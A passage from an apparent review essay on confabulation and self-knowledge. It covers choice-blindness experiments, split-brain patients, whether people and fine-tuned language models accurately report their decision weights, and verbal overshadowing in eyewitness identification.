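Moore and Haggard objected that few participants can have cared which stranger's face was prettier. The Swedish group had already used the method in a supermarket, asking shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, pick one, and sample it again while explaining the choice. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* explains that each container had two compartments, with openings at the top and bottom, so the researchers could switch the samples by turning it over unseen. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when choosing between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than a fifth of the switches as they tasted, and less than half counting later detections.

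People catch more changes to their political opinions. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people filled in a survey of their political attitudes and then explained some of their answers, three of which the researchers had reversed. They corrected 58.4% of the reversals. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment run in Argentina, both face to face and online. It found that people's confidence and their level of agreement with a statement distinguished answers that were easy to manipulate from those that were very hard to manipulate.

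Researchers ran the widest replication during elections in Sweden, Mexico, Chile and Colombia to answer critics who thought Swedes might be unusually conciliatory about politics. Choice blindness was very common in all four countries, according to *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a page from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, the foundation that funded the research. The effect is therefore not limited to Swedes or to photographs of faces, though it is clearly weaker for some kinds of choice.

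### Split-brain patients

Researchers had already seen people invent reasons after surgery for severe epilepsy that cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers joining the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing such patients at the California Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Each half of the brain receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech, so patients seem unable to talk about a picture shown only to the right half. In the best-known case, from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.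 Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes up a sensible story for whatever the person has done.

The researchers had an independent record of what they showed each half of the brain, and it makes the snow a much more likely cause of the shovel choice than the chicken shed. Later doubts concern how much the result shows, because the patients were few and had lived with epilepsy for years. P.S. was also unusual in that the right half of his brain understood a good deal of language. He may have been making a reasonable guess about an odd situation rather than describing something he thought he remembered. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether and where an object had appeared on either side of their visual field, which is hard to explain if the speaking half receives no information about what the other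 half sees. Some researchers have replied that signals may pass between the halves by other routes. In any case, results from divided brains are weak evidence of how often people with intact brains invent their reasons.

### Poor memory

Strangers' faces are easy to forget, and a participant who can't recall which woman she chose has little reason to suspect that the photograph she is handed has been swapped. She would then be wrong about what she had chosen and would have to reconstruct why she chose it. Her reason would still be false, but it would reveal little about people who remember their choices.

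*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) tested whether poor memory alone explains choice blindness. In the study, 88 people rated 20 faces on ten-point scales and then gave reasons for some of their ratings, three of which the researchers had moved by three points. The researchers concluded that poor memory is not enough to cause choice blindness. Memory still seems to matter a good deal, because people detect far more switches when the pictures are easier to remember than unfamiliar faces.

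### Politeness and playing along

Moore and Haggard also suggested that some people suspected a switch but did not like to say so. Johansson and colleagues replied that they had tested close to 500 people, many of whom were astonished to learn about the trick. In the 2005 experiment, 84% of the participants who showed no sign of noticing a switch said, when asked, that they would notice one if someone tried it. It would be strange for someone who had noticed a switch and kept quiet to say this.

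*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which participants were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. They may have been less embarrassed to object, or more willing to believe that something had gone wrong.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers at the University of Tübingen made the strongest case that people can notice a switch without reporting it. They had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer, which switched 8 of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. The researchers then explained the manipulation, showed everyone all the pairs in a new order and asked which ones had been switched. Participants correctly picked out 115 of the 138 switches they had clearly let pass. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine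 said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

These eight people gave false reasons, but they were not confabulating, because they knew they had chosen the other picture. Their answers are evidence about how people behave in experiments, not about introspection.

The case is weaker for faces. When the Tübingen researchers repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women, participants reported about 60% of the switches at the time but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Some of the 20 may have been lucky guesses, since about a third of the pairs they picked had not been switched. But they also failed to pick out nearly half of the switches they had reported at the time, so the later test missed many switches they had noticed.

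The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more after a switch than after an unswitched choice, even when the participant said nothing. With the faces, this happened even for switches that people neither reported nor picked out later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* treats the widening as a sign that people noticed the switch, but a reaction to the switch doesn't show that they were aware of it. An earlier team had seen the same response and attributed it to mental effort.

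The Tübingen result does not apply directly to the card trick, because people who see the wrong picture on a computer can easily suppose that they pressed the wrong key, which is harder to suppose about a photograph they pointed to. The 2005 researchers also let people identify switched photographs, but only if they first said that they had noticed something, which may have let some participants hide what they knew. The true rate of choice blindness for faces is therefore probably lower than the 2005 figures, though nobody has shown that it is close to zero.

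### Changes of preference

A participant who is handed the photograph she rejected may come to like it. If she then praises the woman's dark hair, she may be correctly describing what she likes now and be wrong only about her earlier choice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same faces again and found that a switch made them more likely to choose the face they had first rejected.

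Political opinions can shift in this way too. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reported such shifts in two experiments, the first with 140 people. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the changes were still present about a week later and were largest among people who were allowed to confabulate freely.

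The result suggests that giving reasons for the altered answer helped persuade people of it. If seeing the answer had been enough to change their minds, how much they said in its defense should not have mattered. A confabulated reason may influence a person's next choice, even though it cannot have caused the choice it is supposed to explain.

### Mixing internal evidence with feedback

These readings leave open how much people draw on their own memory of a decision when something in front of them contradicts it. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, measured this using brain recordings. Thirty participants watched a half-transparent face and spiral, one overlaid on the other, and chose which to attend to. A computer program estimated their choice from electrodes on the scalp. The screen then showed one of the two objects as feedback on which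 one the participant had attended to. This feedback matched the program's estimate on three quarters of the trials and contradicted it on the rest. Participants then reported which object they had attended to and how sure they were.

Participants' reports matched the brain record 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. When sixteen of the participants did the task without feedback, their accuracy fell between these figures. Reports were also more accurate when the brain signal strongly favored one object, whichever feedback people saw. Rebouillat and colleagues concluded that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence is weak and unsteady. Šekrst and Geld take this as a warning against treating all verbal reports as equally unreliable because some are wrong.

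The program was right only about 78% of the time on trials where the researchers had told people what to attend to. Its mistakes cannot easily explain the gap between 71% and 57%, because they would lower both figures.

The program's errors are a bigger problem for the finding in the article's title. After false feedback, confident reports matched the record only 46% of the time, and hesitant ones 66%. But suppose a participant always knows what she attended to. When the program misreads her, the supposedly false feedback is true, so she confidently agrees with it and the researchers count her as confabulating. When the program reads her correctly, the feedback is false, and she may answer correctly but with less confidence. The program's errors may therefore account for some of the confident confabulation. Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether weak signals merely marked trials that the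 program had misread, and found no sign of this in the practice trials, but the misread trials are still included in the count.

Participants in this experiment knew that the feedback might deceive them, and they reported what they had attended to, not why. Nobody has a comparable brain record of why a person prefers one face to another. If people combine the same two sources when they give reasons, those with firm preferences should be harder to mislead. Rieznik and colleagues found roughly this with political opinions.

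## Decision weights reported by people, experts and language models

Switching photographs can expose false reasons only for the choices where a switch was made. For ordinary choices, researchers can compare the decision weights a person reports with those fitted to many of her choices. If the two sets are similar, the report is at least accurate.

### How the method works

Suppose the antiques dealer stocks her shop by choosing between two chairs at a time. She compares them on condition, age and carving, each scored from 0 to 1.

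| Attribute | Chair A | Chair B | Her real weight | The weight she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Carving | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A chair's value to her is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its real weight. Chair A comes to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65 and chair B comes to 0.59, so she buys chair A.

A researcher sees only the choice and has to infer the weights from it. If the three attributes had counted equally, chair B would have scored higher, 0.70 to 0.53, so her choice is evidence against equal weights. Many sets of weights would fit this one choice, but far fewer would fit a hundred choices between different chairs.

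People are also inconsistent, particularly when two options are close. The usual model, logistic regression, therefore predicts the probability of each choice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values of the two chairs, and k measures how consistently the dealer follows those values. If k is 10, a gap of 0.06 gives chair A a 65% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 0.30 would give it a 95% chance. A computer searches for the weights that make her actual choices most probable.

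If the search recovers her weights exactly, the correlation between the fitted and reported weights is .60. She is right about age and nearly right about condition, but she reports four times the real weight for carving. A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so it would have been 1 if she had reported exactly half of each real weight. Some researchers therefore also measure the average gap between the two sets of weights, which is 0.13 for her report and 0.17 for the halved one.

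### Professional judges

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies of this kind in 1971. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists making diagnoses from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights the judges stated and the weights that fit their judgments. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how heavily they relied on a few major ones.

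In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) retells a story about a famous radiologist who was asked why he read a shadow on an X-ray as a spreading cancer. He answered, "Because it looks like it!" Slovic contrasts him with experts who list dozens of factors, each with an elaborate rationale, but who may not be describing what they really do.

Slovic's own experiment involved two young stockbrokers. Broker A listed the 11 facts about a company that he needed, at a minimum, to feel comfortable making a recommendation, such as its dividend yield, profit margin trend and prospects for the coming year. Slovic then invented 128 companies that varied on these factors, and both brokers rated each company's stock on a nine-point scale. Broker A had explained in detail why he included each factor, but several had no significant effect on his ratings. Slovic suggested that using all 11 at once may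 have been too difficult.

After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how much he felt each had mattered. The accuracy of these points depended on the statistic used to check them. One index measured how far the average rating moved when a factor changed. Broker A's points were extremely close to this index, and Broker B's were less accurate. The other index measured how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained, and both brokers' points were far from it. This second index depends on the square of each effect, so a factor that moves the ratings twice as far as another counts about four times as much. Squaring makes minor factors look even smaller, so a broker who gives them a modest number of points seems to overstate them. Some of the overstatement in the older studies may therefore come from the choice of statistic.

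Slovic preferred the first index, partly on the ground that experts should have some insight into their own weights. This argument uses the reported weights to choose the measure they are checked against. Broker A's close match with the first index is weaker evidence of insight if the match was a reason for choosing it.

Slovic also found that the effect of some factors depended on others. Broker A treated a high dividend as a good sign when a company's profit margin was falling and as a bad sign when it was rising. When Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern, he readily explained that a company with growing profits should be investing its money, so a large dividend suggests that it has few good uses for it. This explanation is plausible and may be true, but he gave it after seeing the pattern.

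Nisbett and Wilson noticed that almost all the studies in the 1971 review had found at least some match between stated and fitted weights. They argued that clinicians and brokers learn formal rules about what should count, and could have been reciting those rules rather than introspecting. They proposed asking a broker to estimate a colleague's weights as well as his own. If both estimates predicted his own judgments equally well, his self-report would show only what he knew about brokers in general. Slovic's two brokers might have estimated each other's weights badly, since they thought they were similar but their ratings correlated only .32.

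People may also know their weights better than they can put them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's, and many could. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test in which 32 British family doctors looked for their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognize her fitted weights may therefore just have trouble recognizing any policy in that form.

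Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two models of how a person makes judgments, one that a researcher infers from the judgments and one that the person describes. If the two disagree, either model may be wrong.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues argued in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) that studies of people's preferences in the 1970s and 1980s often fitted the wrong model. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, as the dealer does in the example above. But people often take shortcuts. A dealer might look only at condition, or notice that one chair is older than another and ignore how much older. If a researcher fits the wrong model to her choices, she can describe her method correctly and still seem to lack insight.

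### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues designed a task that allowed for these shortcuts. In their first two studies, people chose between hypothetical rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they chose between real films, described by features such as plot and dialogue, and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one.

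The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and rated how well descriptions of three shortcuts matched what they had done. The shortcuts were to go by a single attribute, to count some attributes equally and ignore the rest, and to note only which option was better on each attribute. A person could use none of these or combine some of them, which made six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices. The method that older studies had assumed everyone used was the best fit for only 40% of people. The researchers also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

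Two further studies tested observers. Each observer was matched with an earlier participant, saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned which option that participant had chosen from each pair, and had to press the same button. Observers then estimated the participant's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy. The five studies together included 1,144 people.

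| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made choices | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | about .63 | not tested | about .32 |

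These correlations are high, and Morris and colleagues note that they exceed those in most earlier work. People were less accurate about their method. Guessing would have been right one time in six, so they did two to three times better than chance, but in each study most got at least one shortcut wrong.

In the home studies, about half of the participants based their choices on a single attribute. They could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, and most could. This raised the average correlations only slightly, as the table shows. Participants could also have scored well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, without knowing how they had ranked the others. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations were .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for films. People choosing between films had only a rough idea of how their main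 reasons compared.

The design also avoids Smith and Miller's objection to group averages, since a hundred choices are enough to estimate separate weights for each person. Each person's correlation is noisy because it is calculated from nine pairs of numbers, but the average over more than 200 people is much less so.

### Observers and experts

The comparison with observers makes this stronger evidence than a high correlation alone. In the job applicant experiment, observers who had never seen the file were about as accurate as the participants. Here, observers saw every choice and had money at stake, but still did worse than the participants. For homes, participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. They must have known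 something about their choices that observers could not work out from seeing them.

It is less clear that people knew their weights by introspection. They might instead have inferred them from memories of similar choices, or from general knowledge about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately, and observers who were demographically similar to their partners were no better at guessing the partners' weights. The researchers accept that these checks do not rule out the explanation.

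Another possibility is that many participants settled on a rule early in the task, such as taking the home with the least traffic, and later remembered it. Nisbett and Wilson could have accepted this, because they counted knowing one's own intentions as knowledge of contents. The new results would contradict their theory only if remembering a rule counts as knowledge of the process. Either way, asking a person for her rule would help predict her next choice.

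Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists, most of them academics or graduate students, to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of .44. The highest prediction was .80, made by only three people. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of .32. The experts were much more accurate about method, predicting that 36% of people would name all the shortcuts correctly, which was almost exactly right. Researchers in the field seem to have been too pessimistic about one kind of self-knowledge, at least in a task like this one.

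The task favored accurate reports in several ways. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Every attribute was labeled in a table, which is rarely the case when people choose a real home or film. Making 100 low-stakes choices in a row may also push people toward simple rules that are easy to describe. Morris and colleagues reply that people who used more complicated methods were still fairly accurate, and that boredom and repetition could just as easily have made people choose automatically.

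The study also did not test the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers missed. Participants rated only the nine attributes in the table, and the computer randomized the order of the attributes and which option came first. Morris and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, presumably because such people were not trying. Both participants and researchers could have missed a smaller preference for one side. The researchers suggest that a better test of introspection would add a subtle visual cue that shifts people's choices in a way they don't expect, and check whether they can report the shift.

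Some people described their choices almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance, though some of this spread is probably measurement error. None of the factors measured, including reasoning ability, attention, experience and how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

### Random preferences in language models

Researchers have to estimate the preferences a person had before the experiment, but they can give a language model preferences themselves. Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

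Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 choosers and named them after characters such as Macbeth, who was always shopping for a condo, and Thor, always for a refrigerator. Each chooser had five attributes to consider, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 of each character's choices, 5,000 examples in all. The examples showed which option the character chose but did not include the weights.

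To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated .84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

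The reported weights correlated .54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge about what condo buyers like cannot explain this, because the weights were random. When the original models were asked the same questions without the additional training, their answers correlated only .10 and −.01 with the trained models' decision weights. A trained model also could not have inferred the weights from its choices, because the conversation where it gave its report contained none.

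Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The models had never seen correct reports for the characters they were tested on, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

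Training on reports also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. They introduced 100 new characters, with new kinds of decisions, and let the models choose according to whatever they already associated with those characters. The training raised the correlation between stated and fitted weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. These results are harder to interpret because the weights were no longer random. A model could rely on the fact that most people like space both to choose the larger condo and to report that size matters. Its report would then match its choice even if the report did not draw on the process behind the choice.

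Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with people, citing the correlation of about .80 that Morris and colleagues found. That figure averages a separate correlation for each person, whereas the figure for models pools the attributes of all 100 characters. A pooled measure for people in Morris and colleagues' study gave .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. The models also had five attributes to report instead of nine, and some had been trained to give reports. Both experiments found substantial accuracy, but they cannot establish whether people or models report more accurately.

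### What accurate reports from models leave open

Studies of chain of thought usually test whether a model mentions what influenced its answer, and models often don't. Plunkett and colleagues instead tested whether a model can report an influence when asked about it. They avoided claiming that the models had introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to produce the words "low ceilings" when a question mentions Macbeth's preferences. The report would then be accurate without depending on the process that produces the choices.

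The use of characters makes this possibility more serious. A reader who has watched Macbeth turn down fifty condos with high ceilings could report what she has learned about his preferences without any insight into her own mind. A model's weights may store the same sort of fact. To help test this, researchers could give a second model the same 5,000 choices to read, without training it on them, and ask it to estimate the characters' preferences.

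Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the question, but note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring a process as it happened. For introspection in a strong sense, they require that the report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and that the model represent those states as well as use them. The first condition is not enough because every answer a model gives depends on its internal states. For example, a model uses its activations when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody would call this introspection.

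Researchers disagree about whether any current evidence meets the second condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered models' activations without changing the visible text. It concluded that the resulting reports pointed to a functional form of metacognition, meaning that the models processed information about their own states before answering. Singh and colleagues had tried a related test on four other models, which often mistook an unusual prompt for tampering with their activations. The researchers concluded that such models may detect that something is odd without representing what it is. Neither paper tested reports of decision weights in this way.

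Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, returned to decision weights with newer models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences. All five learned to choose well, and the weights fitted to their choices correlated about .9 with the intended ones. But only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller models gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

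Even the largest model learned to make good choices before it learned to report its weights accurately. In a version that the researchers tuned for the task, the fitted weights early in training correlated .82 with the intended ones, but the model's reports correlated only .25 with its fitted weights. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the researchers had not trained the model on reports in between. Training on choices therefore does not automatically produce accurate reports, though a long enough run can do so in a large model. In a separate test on two sizes of Gemma 4, a family of models from Google, only the larger one gave highly accurate reports, and its accuracy in reporting did not show the same delay.

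To explain the gap between the two copies of Qwen3, Atkinson and colleagues looked for the layers where each copy stored its preferences. Training had added a small set of new weights to each layer, so they could remove these layer by layer and see when the preferences disappeared. The second copy seemed to store its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first. The researchers suspected that a model can put a preference into words only if it is available before the layers that produce the words.

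To test this, the researchers took a medium-sized model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced it to store the preferences in those early layers. Its reports became much more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them, because the researchers deliberately changed the location and the reports changed as predicted.

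They then looked for a way to identify accurate reporting without reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new character, one starting from the early copy and the other from the later copy. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was .34 for the models with accurate reports and .08 for the others. In another test, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, choosing or reporting, and ran the model on the other. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

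These results suggest that the accurate reports and the choices shared a cause inside the model, which would not be necessary if the model had just learned a habit of saying "low ceilings." But all 32 accurate reporters were built on the later copy and all 32 inaccurate ones on the early copy, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the later copy's longer training, regardless of how that training affected the reports. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a low score is not strong evidence that a particular model's reports are wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator," which reports the right weights through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

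## Describing a face and then failing to recognize it

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanations could not affect it. Crime witnesses, however, usually describe the culprit to the police before they look at a lineup. If describing a face makes a person worse at recognizing it, the police may weaken a witness's evidence just by asking for a description.

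To find out, researchers use a performance test. They stage a crime, so they know who did it, and compare people who described the culprit with people who spent the same few minutes on something else.

### The robbery video

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video, less than a minute long, of a simulated bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others listed U.S. states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight men, one of them the robber, and either picked someone or said the robber was not there. Only 39% of those who had described the robber picked him, compared with 64% of those who had listed states.

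The describers' rate of correct identification was 25 percentage points lower, which means about two fifths fewer correct identifications. Writers often mistakenly call this a 25% loss. The describers were also more likely to pick the wrong man or to say wrongly that the robber was absent.

In another experiment, people described the robber right after the video and saw the lineup ten minutes later. The describers again did worse, with 49% correct against 71% of the others. People also recognized colors less well after describing them. But describing what the robber had said did not impair memory for his words. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler therefore thought that describing something impairs memory for it when it is hard to put into words, and they named this effect verbal overshadowing. Later studies reported it for voices, maps and the taste of wine. With maps, describing the layout impaired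 people's memory for straight-line distances but not for routes, which are easy to describe.

The last of the 1990 face experiments limited the time people had to answer. It used photographs instead of the video and did not allow the answer "not present." According to Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, the experimenters reasoned that a person looking at a photograph first retrieves an accurate visual memory and then a second one influenced by the description, so someone in a hurry should have to rely on the first. Hurrying did reduce the harm from describing the face, which suggests that the description had not erased the original memory.

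### Weaker results and a mistake in the timing

Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the result. *Why do words hurt?* lists several successful replications from the following years and two failures, in 1992 and 1993. In 2001 a meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found an average effect of .12, on a scale similar to an ordinary correlation. If about half of all witnesses pick the right man, this corresponds to a drop of roughly 12 percentage points, half the original figure. In 2012 Francis suggested that even this smaller effect might appear only because journals published just the successes, and he compared it to findings in parapsychology.

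To settle the matter, the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* organized a replication in which many laboratories followed one protocol, fixed in advance. In *Turning the Lens* (2014), Schooler recalls that he supplied the original video and photographs and checked the protocol, but overlooked a mistake. The organizers meant to repeat the first 1990 experiment, in which people described the robber after a 20-minute delay and then went straight to the lineup. The protocol instead had participants describe him right after the video and then wait 20 minutes for the lineup. Schooler learned of the mistake in November 2013, when the first round was almost complete. Before analyzing any results, the replication team began a second round with the original timing.

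The *Registered Replication Report* (2014) therefore contains two large experiments that differ only in the order of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of people who correctly picked the robber in each of these and in the original experiments.

| | Described right after the video | Described 20 minutes later, just before the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, no description | 71% | 64% |
| 1990, description | 49% | 39% |
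| 2014, no description | 55% | 54% |
| 2014, description | 51% | 38% |

Describing the robber right after the video lowered the rate of correct identification by 4 percentage points, and describing him after a delay lowered it by 16. The larger drop confirms that verbal overshadowing exists and can be substantial. The smaller drop had a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, and of the 31 laboratories that tested immediate description, 10 found that describers did better and three found no difference. A single laboratory using this timing could easily have concluded that there was no effect.

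The mistake made the replication more informative, but it did not show why the timing matters, because it changed two intervals together. The people who suffered the larger loss had waited longer before describing the robber and had seen the lineup sooner after describing him. Schooler pointed out that the police would want to know which interval was responsible. Harm from waiting before the description would be a serious concern, since officers rarely interview a witness immediately, but harm from seeing a lineup right after the description would matter less, since that is also rare.

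Schooler welcomed the result as clear support for verbal overshadowing, but the effect had still shrunk, and he discussed why. The 1990 experiments were small, and small experiments tend to be published when chance has favored the effect, so repeating them usually gives a smaller figure. Changes in procedure that nobody recognizes as important can also weaken an effect, as had just been shown with the timing. Schooler found both explanations reasonable but still felt that "something else may be going on." He wrote that he had several times obtained strong results with a new experimental design, then found them increasingly hard to repeat. He thought scientists should be willing to consider unconventional causes.

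Selection seems enough to explain his experience. A researcher who tries many designs will tend to pursue the ones that gave striking results the first time, and some of those results will have been partly due to chance. The later results will then be weaker even if nothing unusual is happening.

*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* used new materials instead of the robbery video and also found that both age groups made fewer correct identifications after describing the culprit. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found the same effect in adults and in children as young as seven. However, *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes improves later recognition.

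### Caution or poorer memory

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for verbal overshadowing. The description may replace or compete with the visual memory. Describing a face may lead people to examine faces feature by feature, when they would do better to take in the whole. Or people who have struggled to describe a face may realize how hard the task is and become less willing to pick anyone. Clare and Lewandowsky proposed this last explanation in 2004. It is worth testing first because, if it is right, the witness's memory is unharmed.

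The 1990 and 2014 experiments with the robbery video could not properly test whether describing the robber made witnesses worse at recognizing him or only more cautious, because every lineup contained him. A cautious witness picks the robber less often, but also picks innocent men less often. Researchers can see this second effect only if they show some witnesses a lineup without the robber.

Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes did this in four experiments with the original video, reported in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. (This is Brent Wilson, not the Timothy Wilson who studied the shoppers.) Two experiments used lineups of six, and two used a "showup," in which the witness sees one photograph and says whether it is the robber. The showups are the simpler example. Almost 1,200 students took part in each showup experiment, and about half saw a photograph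 of the robber while the rest saw one of an innocent man.

The standard way to separate memory from caution is signal detection theory. It assumes that every photograph gives the witness some feeling of familiarity, and that she says yes if the feeling is strong enough to pass a threshold. A cautious witness has a high threshold. A witness with a good memory finds the robber much more familiar than an innocent man, wherever she sets the threshold. The usual measure of memory, d′, is the average difference in familiarity between the robber and an innocent man, divided by the ordinary spread in familiarity:

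d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false identification rate)

A hit is a yes to the robber, and a false identification is a yes to an innocent man. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who is only guessing says yes to both men equally often, so their d′ is 0.

| | Hits | False identifications | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
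| *First experiment* | | | |
| No description | 65% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Described right after the video | 57% | 18% | 1.09 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| No description | 68% | 25% | 1.14 |
| Described after 20 minutes | 43% | 17% | 0.78 |

In the first experiment, the describers identified the robber less often, but they also accused fewer innocent men, and their d′ was no lower. They had become more cautious, with no sign that their memory had suffered. If everyone had been tested with the robber present, the drop in correct identifications would have been taken for verbal overshadowing.

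In the second experiment, the describers were again more cautious, but this explains only part of the loss. If their memory had been as good as the other group's, d′ would have stayed at 1.14, and a threshold high enough to reduce hits to 43% would have reduced false identifications to about 9%. The actual rate was 17%, so the describers were also worse at telling the robber from an innocent man.

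Wilson and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, so they could compare the groups at several confidence thresholds instead of one. Again, describing the robber immediately made no significant difference to people's ability to tell him from an innocent man, while describing him after a delay reduced it. A direct test of d′ for the delayed descriptions fell just short of statistical significance, but the pattern was stronger in the lineup experiments, where a delayed description reduced hits from 62% to 38% and false identifications only from 9% to 7%. An immediate description had no harmful effect.

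The small loss in accuracy that the replication team found with immediate descriptions may therefore have come from caution alone. In both rounds of the 2014 replication, the describers' extra errors were all "not present" answers, as we would expect if describing the robber made them more cautious. But poorer memory could also produce these errors, since people are less likely to pick out a robber who looks less familiar.

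A pure caution account also predicts that the harm will disappear if witnesses have to pick somebody. The evidence conflicts. Clare and Lewandowsky found no harm when they removed the "not present" option, but describers still did worse in Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's experiment with limited response time, which also lacked that option.

It is more useful for a court to know how far to trust a witness who does identify someone. Among people who were highly confident in a lineup identification, 91% of those who had given a delayed description were right, compared with 95% of those who had not described the robber. With single photographs, the figure was 87% for both groups. These percentages depend on how often the suspect is guilty. In the experiments, the lineup or photograph included the robber for roughly half the witnesses, which may not match the rate in real cases. Still, confidence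 was a far better guide to a witness's accuracy than whether she had given a description.

### Replaced memories and feature-by-feature processing

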